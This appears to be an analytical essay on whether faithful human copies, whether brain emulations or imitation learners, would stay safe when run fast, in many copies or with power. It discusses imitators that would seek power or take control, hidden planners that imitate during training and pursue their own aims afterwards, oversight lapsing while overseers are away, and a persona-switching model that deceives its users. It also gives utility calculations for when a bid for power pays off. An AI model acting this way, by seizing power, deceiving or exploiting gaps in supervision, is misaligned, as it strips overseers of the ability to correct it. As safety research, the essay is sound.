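# Whether a faithful copy of a human stays trustworthy when it is fast, numerous or powerful

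## What a faithful human copy is and what has to be judged

A faithful human copy is a computer program that acts as one particular living person, its original, would act in the same situation, however its makers built it. No such program exists. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy dominated by copied minds. People who work on AI safety became interested in the idea because a copied human would start out with human values, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a machine mind designed from scratch. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes research on copying brains but concedes that a finished copy would be more or less an aligned AI, one whose aims fit human interests, and might protect humanity from unaligned AI.

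Most of the difficulty comes from the words "in the same situation". The essay's test is that a copy behave "truly as a human" over long stretches of time, but as a human who is running as a computer program. A faithful copy of a cautious accountant would therefore act as the accountant would after waking up in a data center, thinking a thousand times faster than every colleague and able to duplicate itself, and it may no longer be cautious. Nobody has seen the original in that position, so a lifetime of good references is weaker evidence of how the copy will behave than it looks.

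A copy might also decide to rewrite its own mind. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports the investor Jaan Tallinn's worry that emulated people might gain an edge by giving up part of their humanity. A mind that did this would no longer be a faithful copy of anyone, and judging whether to trust it would be a problem about AI in general.

### Two ways of making a copy

One way to copy a person is to train an imitation learner, a system that learns to predict and reproduce what humans do without receiving rewards for outcomes. Given enough of one person's writing, speech and choices, it might come to act as that person would. The other way is brain emulation, a hypothetical method in which engineers would scan a brain and run its workings on a computer. The resulting copy is called an emulation, an upload or an em. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain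 simulation*, Max Schons, who led a 2025 survey of the field, explains that an emulation reproduces the architecture that gave rise to a behavior, while a large language model (a system trained to predict text) reproduces the behavior.

Dearnaley (2023) points out in *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of copied minds, that the copying method would hardly matter if the copy were perfect. It matters a good deal when the copy is imperfect, because an imitation can match everything on record about a person and still behave differently afterwards. A project can also combine methods. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that a project that uses machine learning to fill gaps in its brain data could produce something that is just like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly diverges.

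Imitating individuals was already a business by late 2026. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, put the startup's valuation at $2 billion. The best-known result started from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the resulting programs matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched themselves two weeks later. Such scores can overstate how well a program captures an individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's own deviation from the average. Guessing the average every time beat the language models in all four of their datasets. Where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable, which shows that people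 did differ in lasting ways. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions (compared with most people, a person may like jazz and dislike cilantro). The models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found an average correlation of 0.20 between people and their digital twins across 164 outcomes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found that models do better with people near the middle of a personality trait than with people at the extremes, so exceptional people may be harder to copy. These tests used models older than the best of late 2026 and may understate what imitation can now do. Even so, the builders themselves aim for less than a faithful copy, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) treats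 every twin as "a lossy representation" that need only be close enough to be useful.

Brain emulation had got as far as insects. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest wiring map of a whole brain so far, which covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form a memory. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote of such demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map counts the connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties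 of each cell. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts the number of people working directly on brain emulation at under 500. By the definition in its executive summary, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, nobody had yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron and spike by spike, in any animal. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate of $7–21 billion just to check the wiring map of a mouse brain by hand. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many. A Stanford project, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), will train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging, but the data will come from roughly 100 people, so the result would not obviously be a copy of any one of them.

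### Why fidelity does not settle safety

If one of these methods produces an exact copy, the copy has its original's tastes, loyalties, grudges and ambitions, and its original's ability to lie. A mind with human desires can still be dangerous to humans, as Stalin was, and Dearnaley calls the inference from human values to safety "dangerously false". Someone with human desires wants food, security, status and admiration, mostly for themselves and the people close to them. Caring whether strangers get what they want is a separate disposition, which people have in limited and very uneven amounts.

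Dearnaley grants that most people have a working conscience and a sense of fairness, so a copy would start much closer to decency than a machine with some arbitrary goal. The argument shows that an exact copy inherits a person's selfishness along with their conscience, but not which of them would win. Much of the evidence comes from autocrats, who may be a biased sample of humanity, as Dearnaley acknowledges. A further step in the argument seems harder to escape. Courts and police keep people with ordinary abilities more or less civil because they can usually catch and hold them. Part of a person's good conduct therefore depends on surroundings that no brain scan would capture, and a copy too capable for the courts to catch or hold would lose that part.

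In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, gave the name "human safety problems" to the wider worry that many of the ways AI systems fail have counterparts in people. Machine learning systems tend to work well on inputs like those they learned from and to go wrong on unfamiliar ones, a weakness known as distributional shift. They also have blind spots that an adversary can find and exploit. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as a badly designed AI, full of security holes, and "safe" only in "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

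One of Dai's examples is a person who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to switch the game off? What if the player saves it first, but never means to resume it? Our moral instincts formed in a world where such questions did not come up, so Dai would not trust a first instinctive answer to them. An early reply to Dai argued the opposite, that instinct is the safety check and reflection is what goes wrong, as when a grand theory of society implies that a class of people should be killed and people instinctively reject it. Dai came to think that each should check the other. The question becomes practical with a fast copy, which may have years to reflect between one conversation with a human and the next. These are arguments by analogy, so they give a reason to look for problems but don't show how large those problems are.

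### Speed, number and influence

Three things about the copy's situation would be new, and each can change without the others.

A copy's speed factor is how many times faster it thinks than a living person. Subjective time is the time a copy lives through. If *s* is the speed factor, *N* the number of copies and *t* the calendar time, each copy lives through *s* × *t* of subjective time, and together the copies do *N* × *s* × *t* of thinking. A speed factor of 1,000 gives the following results.

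| Calendar time | Subjective time for one copy | Thinking done by 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 person-years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 person-years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | about 2,700 person-years |
| 1 week | 19 years | about 19,000 person-years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 1 million person-years |

The table counts every hour. A copy that sleeps eight hours in twenty-four, as its original does, gets through a third less.

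A million copies running at ordinary human speed and a single copy running a million times faster would both produce 2,700 person-years of thinking in a day. Each of the million copies would be one day older at the end, while the single copy would have lived for 2,700 years. A longer life gives a mind more time to change in what it cares about (value drift), whereas a large number of copies brings the risk that many go wrong together because they share the same fault (correlated failure). A buyer would probably look first at the total amount of thinking, but that total is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell these dangers apart.

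Speed also weakens supervision. If a copy runs a thousand times faster than a human, an overseer's one-hour lunch leaves it unsupervised for about six weeks of its life, and a weekend from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning leaves it unsupervised for about seven years.

Influence means the money, machines, people and offices that a copy can direct, and it can't be calculated from speed and number. A single slow copy could hold a presidency, while a thousand fast ones might only check proofs. In practice, though, faster or more numerous copies would tend to have more influence. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece on Hanson's book, describes how fast hardware and repeated copying could turn one uploaded brain into "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers" that humanity could hardly keep up with. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*,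 Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) judged that slower computers would make emulation safer because its effects would arrive more gradually. They also argued that emulation is more likely to destabilize world politics if computer security is so weak that processing time is easy to steal. By the same reasoning, an owner controls the number of copies only as long as they can keep the file from being stolen.

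### Four grades of failure

"Safe" can have several meanings, because a copy could fail in several ways. At worst, it might cause human extinction. Less severely, it might take and keep power that nobody granted it, leaving people alive but under its control. It might abuse an office it was given, by taking bribes, favoring friends or punishing critics. Or it might do its honest best and still get the answer wrong.

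The grade depends on the result, not the motive. An honest mistake that killed everyone would count as extinction, and so would a process in which nobody killed anyone. Scientific American raises the possibility that uploads would capture all the income in the economy, after which biological humans would die out unless the uploads chose to support them. The important distinction is between abusing an office and taking control. Auditors, courts and voters can correct a corrupt official or a bad decision as long as they still have the power to act, but a takeover removes that power.

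People who disagree about copies are often judging different grades of trustworthiness. The computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued against the claim that imitation learners would cause extinction, but one could accept their whole case and still expect a copy to take bribes. Dearnaley considers uploading more dangerous than AI and calls it an existential risk, but the outcome Dearnaley describes is mostly dictatorship. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* finds the risk of a true copy probably worth taking, because the alternative it considers is an AI that wipes everyone out. Its conclusion therefore conflicts less with Dearnaley's than it seems to.

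Anyone deciding whether to run a copy has a series of judgements to make, and the later ones lean on the earlier:

1. Is the copy goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, including in situations it has not met before?
2. Would it be power-seeking, trying to gain or keep control over people, resources or institutions beyond what it was granted?
3. What does power do to people who get it, in experiments and in the records of rulers and officials?
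4. Which person should be the original?
5. How long can a copy run before its values change?
6. How many copies of one person should run at once?
7. If copies can themselves be copied, which kinds will come to make up most of the population (copy selection), and might some form superorganisms, groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group?
8. How much speed and authority should the copies have?
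9. Who or what else could hold the same power, and would they be any safer with it?

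## Checking whether a copy of a goal-directed person has goals itself

Suppose a program copies an ambitious hotelier so well that it answers every email as the hotelier would. It might want to own the largest hotel chain in the country, or it might only be good at predicting what someone with that wish would type. The difference is invisible in most emails, but it matters in situations the hotelier never faced, because a program with the hotelier's goal would look for any way to get the hotels built.

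### Borrowed goals

In the essay just before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) in his series, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked whether people would build goal-directed AI at all, and offered imitation learning as a way to get a program that acts in the world without being goal-directed. Wei Dai objected in the comments that an imitator that can't cope with new situations is really just a tool, while one that can cope has to predict what the person would do in them. If the person decides by working out how to reach a goal, Dai didn't see how the imitator could predict the decision without doing the same sort of reasoning.

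Rohin Shah accepted that an imitator would be about as goal-directed as the people it imitates, who are only partly so. But Shah also imagined an assistant program that helps him pursue goal X and switches to goal Y when he does. To Shah, this program seemed directed at "whatever goal Rohin has" and never really at X. It would lack many instrumental goals, which are aims that help with almost any other aim, such as staying switched on or collecting money. For instance, it would have no reason to stop Shah from giving up on X.

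Another commenter asked what would make the program switch. If someone trained a network on Shah's behavior during the X period and then froze it, the network would presumably carry on with X. Shah had been imagining a system that keeps learning from the person. The commenter then asked whether such a system would be as goal-directed as a human. Shah replied that it might be if the imitation were perfect, but that a real imitator would be held back by uncertainty about what the person wanted. It would acquire a resource the way it had seen the person acquire it, but if offered a resource it had never seen, it might first try to find out what the person would do. Shah admitted that imitation learning as then practiced did not ensure this, and that the imitator might take the new resource, leave it alone or burn it.

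I think Dai fairly clearly has the better argument about a faithful copy. Shah's safeguards are uncertainty about the person and a continuing connection to them, and a faithful copy has neither. If the hotelier retires to grow roses, the copy goes on building hotels. It also has the hotelier's instrumental goals, such as keeping a healthy bank balance.

A different comment in the same discussion is more reassuring. A more capable person gets better at achieving their own objectives, whereas a more capable imitator should only become a closer likeness of the same person. That is a good reason to worry less about larger networks and additional data, but it doesn't cover speed and number, which don't improve the likeness. A copy running 1,000 times as fast resembles the hotelier exactly as well as it did before, and it can put 2.7 years of planning into each day.

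### When the simplest planner is not a human one

Dai's worry was that an imitator would plan as the person does. The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that it would plan in some other way. The argument has three steps:

1. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate them, with a preference for simple explanations, should end up with a good approximation of the planning.
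2. It shouldn't end up with exactly the right process.
3. The result might therefore be a planner whose aims differ from the person's, and such a planner would probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous.

Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. The imitator might infer the same planner without the limit, because that planner is shorter to describe. Krueger later explained that the concern was superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. Krueger is tentative in the essay, and allows that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that designers could choose a type of model that can't easily represent planning.

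In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter reject the argument. As they read it, the argument predicts that a learner will classify some human actions as the optimal way to achieve some goal X, and will then pursue X optimally in similar situations, which usually means taking control of everything that could help. They reply that nobody has ever behaved optimally in that sense. An author may agonize for hours over the wording of a paper, for example, but does not first take over the world to improve the chance of getting it right. Even if a few human actions did look optimal, the learner's model would still have to fit the rest of its data. It would have to be "a curiously cumbersome model" that predicts ordinary human behavior almost everywhere and perfect planning in a few special contexts.

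A made-up example shows how strong this reply is. In many theoretical models of learning, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its initial probability. Suppose the description "plans optimally" is 20 bits shorter than "plans like this person". The optimal planner then starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1 in its favor, or about a million to one. Each observed action multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. If every action is twice as likely from the human planner, the odds change as follows.

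| Actions observed | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for the optimal planner |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 for the optimal planner |
| 20 | even |
| 30 | 1,024 to 1 for the human planner |
| 40 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for the human planner |

Twenty actions cancel the head start, and another twenty reverse it. The actions have to be separate pieces of evidence, so forty refusals of the same dinner invitation wouldn't count as forty, but a few years of someone's email should contain far more than enough. Cohen and Hutter are right about a planner that behaves differently from people all the time.

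The calculation relies on every action being twice as likely from a human, though. If both hypotheses give an action the same probability, observing it leaves the odds unchanged, however many times it is repeated. In Krueger's case, one hypothesis is that the hotelier cares about the next ten years, and the other is that the hotelier cares about all future years equally. Suppose leaving out the limit saves three bits, so that the odds start at 8 to 1 for the limitless version. If both versions are equally likely to make every choice on record, such as paying the staff or fixing the roof, the odds will stay at 8 to 1. The two versions may first choose differently when the copy, running a thousand times faster than its original, has a thousand years of subjective time ahead of it in a single calendar year.

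Cohen and Hutter's point about cumbersome models applies to a different rival, which behaves like the hotelier in familiar situations and like an optimal planner elsewhere. Its description must include where the switch happens. If that takes 10 bits, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the plain human hypothesis and stay there, because no observation favors either. So it matters a lot whether the limits on human planning make the description of a person longer or are already part of the shortest description. We can't learn which from more data of the same kind.

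The absence of takeovers from the human record is also weaker evidence than Cohen and Hutter suggest. It is strong evidence against a superhuman planner, who might have succeeded. But a planner with limitless aims and ordinary abilities would not have tried to seize the world from a hotel office, because the attempt would have failed. Running that planner a thousand times faster would give it some of the ability it lacked.

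In an online discussion, Krueger called the argument that the data would rule out superhuman planners very good, but raised a worry about timing. Neural networks often seem to learn a general idea first and then correct it. A network might learn to plan before it learns the ways in which human planning is bounded and lazy, and it could be dangerous in between. This risk would last only until training had produced a faithful copy.

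### Asking the original

One remedy is to have the imitator detect when its hypotheses disagree. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which weights its hypotheses by their probability, isn't cautious enough. It is never certain enough to rule out every strange action the person would never take, and an AI system that uses the imitator as its guide while pursuing a reward can exploit the actions that haven't been ruled out. The paper describes the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". A safer rule would be "Don't do anything I might never do".

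*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that comes closer to the safer rule. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the person. Suppose one leading hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the hotelier would launch a hostile bid for a rival chain, and another gives 10%. An imitator that takes the lower figure for each option launches the bid with probability 10%, declines with probability 10% and asks with probability 80%. The paper proves a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge. The questions become rare as the imitator learns.

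Asking the hotelier would be an attractive safeguard for a slow copy, but at a speed factor of 1,000, a ten-minute wait is about a week for the copy. The answer may also be unreliable, since the hotelier has never been in the copy's position and can only guess. The proof shows only that the imitator is roughly as safe as the hotelier, which won't help if the hotelier would launch the bid.

### Planning inside the imitator

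Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more generally in 2023 that a system that can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must itself be able to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. As Cohen and Hutter spell out the argument, the part that does this reasoning will probably discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and will then do so.

Their first objection is that imitating people requires only the human kind of planning, which they call "a bit lazy, pretty high quality". Their second, which they consider more basic, is that a planning subroutine returns a plan but doesn't carry it out. It takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions cause. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes, the subroutine returns a list of emails to write and payments to make, but something else would have to send the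 emails. The plan could carry itself out only if the available actions were changes to the memory of the machine that the subroutine runs on, and imitating a human planner doesn't require that.

This seems a good answer to the fear of a subroutine with its own agenda. It offers little reassurance to someone who wants to run a copy, because people usually run one to get things done. When the hotelier's copy decides which emails to write and the software around it sends them, the software is carrying out the hotelier's plan. Cohen and Hutter's case then rests on the claim that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept human extinction.

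*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a large language model that imitates people imitates beings with goals, including self-preservation. Even when the instructions don't mention a goal, the model may infer that a certain type of person would have it and write what that person would write to achieve it. A faithful copy of one particular person, such as the hotelier, has to make the same kind of inference, because much of what that person wants is never written down.

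### Optimization that produces imitation

An imitator of a goal-directed person could plan because that person plans, in which case its optimization results from the imitation. Or it could contain a planner with some other aim, which imitates the person because imitation serves that aim. The two may produce the same output, just as an accountant and a thief posing as an accountant may fill in identical tax returns. The accountant thinks about deductions as part of the job, while the thief thinks about how to pass for an accountant and fills in the return to do so.

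A program that imitates a person may plan because the person does, or because a hidden planner is using the imitation for its own aim. Watching the program can't distinguish these cases as long as imitation serves that aim, but they call for different checks. Knowing what the person is like helps in the first case but is irrelevant in the second, where the program was never a faithful copy.

Yudkowsky described a hidden planner of this kind in 2008. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to. Those decisions serve the goal of accuracy, and more resources would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that a component making such decisions would have seen them affect only the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of its own influence covers only that computation, so it would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world.

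They also consider whether a hidden planner could imitate well during training, so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue its own aim afterwards. They point out that the planner's only useful function during training is to approve the output of whichever part does the imitating, which requires no planning. Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with something that always approves. They say this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built, but it does suggest that a hidden planner would be hard to maintain in a system that learns only by imitation.

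Experience with early language models suggested the same thing. It was much easier to get them to plan by having them imitate people who plan than by creating situations where they needed a plan to predict people. This is weaker evidence about systems that are also trained heavily on results, which are no longer strictly imitation learners.

### What an imitation can miss

People often defend imitation as a safety method because it promises a program that, in the words of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, "never does anything you wouldn't do". His *Against mimicry* shows how an imperfect imitator can break that guarantee. In his example, a person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as a human does. By several natural measures of likeness, the robot's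 best imitation is to fail every time, because the person never stacks blocks slowly. The owner wants the robot to succeed slowly, even though the person wouldn't do that. So a high score for likeness doesn't show that an imitator has picked up the person's goal.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation can capture a person as they are now but not how they learn. He thinks language models are good at imitating "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate the process that took Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to follow someone who spends years building a new field of knowledge.

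Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by adjusting its own internal weights over a million rounds. Someone trains an imitator on the whole record of those rounds, then freezes the imitator's weights. To continue the record, the frozen imitator would have to work out what millions of further adjustments would do to the other program. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to do this is to run the other program's learning method, which would no longer be imitation.

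Commenters suggested that a model could write notes to itself and learn to use them well. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about a model given a textbook on linear algebra, a subject it has never seen. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so that sentences which meant nothing at first begin to make sense, but the model reads every line, including its own notes, with the same weights as before. One critic thought that good enough notes could get around this by explaining new ideas in terms the model already understood. Another pointed to work from February 2026 by the AI company Sakana on turning a document almost instantly into an update to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't think such methods amounted to real continual learning. He didn't deny that someone may invent an AI that has it, but claimed that imitation won't produce it.

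If Byrnes is right, a fast imitation goes out of date quickly. Joe's month of study takes 43 minutes at a speed factor of 1,000, and a copy that can't learn as Joe learns will soon stop acting as Joe would. Its makers could add another method of learning, but then its goals might change. For example, a Pac-Man program that imitates players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it went on learning from its score. Brain emulation should avoid this problem in principle because it also copies the machinery of learning. But the scan would have to capture that machinery, and the fly replica of 2026 couldn't form a memory.

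### Characters in language models

Large language models are the closest thing to a working test of these arguments. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. They say later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals and beliefs, as it does for a character in a novel, even if the underlying model has none.

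The evidence is strongest on how models generalize. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans. The two behaviors have no technical connection, but someone who would do one is more likely to do the other. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because doing as asked isn't a sign of malice. A study of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o found a pattern that largely controlled the misbehavior and also appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Models also make mistakes that fit a human character better than a computer program. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer.

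So a system trained to imitate can acquire something that works like a character's goals and carry it into situations its training didn't cover. This supports Dai. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) finds that even the apparent sense of self in trained models belongs mainly to the Assistant persona. Some trained models can recognize their own writing, while models that have learned only to predict text can't.

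It is less clear how much of the behavior comes from the character. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message, written in a user's voice, which said that a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The version from before Assistant training usually gave the two results about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the Assistant wasn't the one speaking. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the extreme view that a trained model only predicts text.

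A copy made by asking a commercial assistant to play a person is likely to show the same kind of leakage. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters from 40 stories, and at 3,846 decision points they compared each character's choice with the one the model made without the character. About three times in four, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. A copy of the hotelier made this way would probably be more cautious than the hotelier, so a safety test on it could make a more faithful copy look safer than it is.

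Goals can also come from the way a system chooses between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Bob when asked about the Olympics and as Alice otherwise. The system would then deceive its users, even though an examiner who interviewed Alice and Bob separately would find that both were honest.

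Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They think much heavier training after the text-prediction stage could produce goals that don't belong to any character. Such training grew substantially in 2025, but they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful that year.

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), J. Bostock accepts the account as roughly true but argues that it will fail above human ability, because the training text contains no real superintelligent AI for a model to imitate. A model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate from a human-like character, and repeated training on programming and math problems is nothing like the way people would choose to grow. Bostock therefore expects it to arrive at different values. One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own minds would have no example to follow either, so the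 objection applies to nearly every route to superhuman ability.

A brain emulation that only ran faster would avoid most of this, since each of its thoughts would still be a human thought. An imitation learner would have more trouble, because nobody in its training data has experienced a thousand years in one calendar year. It would have to extrapolate even if it never became smarter than the person it imitates.

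Another commenter doubted that a model's motives would change suddenly when it became superintelligent, and expected its existing motives to mostly persist. On this view, the danger is a character whose goals were bad from the start and who acts virtuous only until it has enough power not to need to. A copy of an ambitious person who behaves well mainly because other people could stop them would be like that.

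## Judging whether an ambitious person's copy would seek power

The hotelier may never have tried to take over a country because they don't want to, or because the attempt would obviously fail. A faithful copy would have the same wishes but could have a better chance of success. Whoever decides whether to run it therefore has to work out how much of an ordinary person's restraint comes from character and how much comes from never having had a realistic chance.

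### What the absence of takeovers shows

Cohen and Hutter argue that the restraint would carry over to an imitation learner. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An imitation learner that took control and let everyone die would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell apart from one. Because training pushes the learner to be indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome should have to defend every step of the argument. They also want regulators to treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible.

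In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett agreed that imitation learners were probably safe but disagreed with the paper's reasoning. He argued that no human has controlled humanity because no human has been able to, so history has no examples of people who could have taken control and chose not to. He thought imitation learners were probably safe only because they probably wouldn't become powerful enough to do much harm. That is weaker reassurance, since almost any AI design is safe if the system stays weak.

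Another commenter defended the paper by arguing that extra wealth matters less the more of it a person has. Someone who receives $10 million will probably put it in index funds rather than gamble it for a chance at $10 trillion. Barnett agreed that a good imitator would avoid very large risks for this reason, but thought many people would take $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could keep and spend it. Barnett thought the share might be under half, but would be surprised if it were under 10%.

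The commenter also argued that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would regard a sudden rise as out of character. Barnett replied that the pace reflects what people can do, not what they want. The commenter also expected that many imitators would exist at once and hold each other back. Barnett accepted this, but that safety depends on the copy having rivals of similar strength, whatever its motives, so someone deciding whether to run the first fast copy can't count on it.

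Barnett's objection weakens only half of Cohen and Hutter's argument. Their claim that few people would accept extinction is about what people want, and Barnett was fairly confident of it too. (People like power partly because others praise them for it, as the commenter noted, and after extinction nobody would be left to do so.) Their claim about control concerns what people have managed to do. So the argument gives good reason to expect that a faithful copy wouldn't exterminate humanity, but little reason to expect that the copy wouldn't try to rule humanity.

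### The odds at which the same person says yes

Suppose the hotelier has logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount to them, say one point. A bid for power would multiply their resources by 10,000 if it succeeded, a gain of four points, and cut them to a thousandth if it failed, a loss of three. If *p* is the chance of success, the bid is worth making when 4*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

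At a 0.1% chance of success, the bid is worth −2.993 points, which is almost as bad as certain failure. At 90% it is worth +3.3 points, which is as good as a guaranteed 2,000-fold increase in resources. The hotelier's values are the same in both cases. If the hotelier has spent forty years turning down bids with a 0.1% chance of success, we learn that they need a better chance than that before they will bid, but not whether they need 2% or 99%.

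The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Suppose a more cautious person values each tenfold increase in resources a tenth as much as the one before. That person would need a 99.9% chance of success to make the same bid, and would be much safer to copy. But both people turn down every bid available to them in ordinary life, so their records may look identical.

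Logarithmic utility also weakens the argument about gradual gains. Someone with this utility should accept a deal that will either double or halve everything they own whenever doubling is more likely. Fourteen more doublings than halvings would multiply their resources by about 16,000. If each deal has a 60% chance of success, getting there takes 70 deals on average. No single deal looks like a grab for power, and at one deal a year most people would die before they finished. A copy with a speed factor of 1,000 could do seventy years of thinking in under four weeks, although the banks and sellers it deals with would slow it down.

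The model leaves out most of what people mean by character. A conscience might, for example, take two points off the hotelier's result whether or not the bid succeeded, which would raise the threshold to 71%. If it took off four points or more, the hotelier would refuse at any odds. Loyalty to the people who would lose out could have the same effect. But some people enjoy power for its own sake. If holding power were worth two points on top of the resources it brought, the threshold would fall to 33%. A reference from a former employer is unlikely to show how strong any of these motives are.

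### How many people want power over others

To measure how much people value power, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, let subjects give up as much as $2 of their $12.30 for the right to set a stranger's pay anywhere between nothing and $16.30. They later offered the same subjects the same final payments, but without the right to choose the amount. Anyone who gave up money the first time but not the second must have valued the choice itself. About 36% of subjects did. Almost none did when the recipient was a charity, or when a computer would pick the stranger's pay at random, so they seem to have wanted to decide directly what another person received.

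In *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), people chose how much power to buy. Many bought more than they used, and many paid as much for control over worthless points as for control over money. About 28% of participants only raised their partner's earnings, 10% only lowered them, and 37% did both at different times. The remaining 24% bought power once or never.

The largest of these experiments, Gomez-Martinez and Herz's *Who wants Power?* (2025), covered six countries. The researchers first found two ways of dividing money between strangers that a participant considered equally good. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them personally instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Of 1,514 people, 41.4% would pay something to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. Those who wanted to choose gave up 8.2% of their money on average.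 People with a stronger taste for power also cared less about equality and viewed government by strong leaders or the army more favorably.

A copy of a randomly chosen person therefore has roughly a two-in-five chance of enjoying power over others for its own sake. The experiments don't show that the taste is strong. Someone who pays a dollar to set a stranger's wages may not want to run a country, and the buyers faced no resistance and took no risk. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, also found that people on average rated power among their least important values, in national samples from 13 countries and among teachers in 56 nations and students in 54. But people may not like to admit to wanting power, and those an owner would most like to copy, such as successful founders and executives, may want it more than the average person does.

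In 2016 the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues reported nine studies, from Europe, the United States and India, on whether people want power for influence over others or for autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. People who experienced their power as autonomy wanted power more, while experiencing it as influence made no such difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power. This doesn't contradict the economists' findings, because they deliberately kept autonomy out of their experiments and measured any remaining taste for influence.

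Climbing a hierarchy may be a poor way to satisfy a desire for autonomy. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (2017) pooled data on about 800 people and found that those with more influence over others did not have correspondingly more autonomy. A person who climbs to be free might therefore reach a high position, feel no freer and keep climbing.

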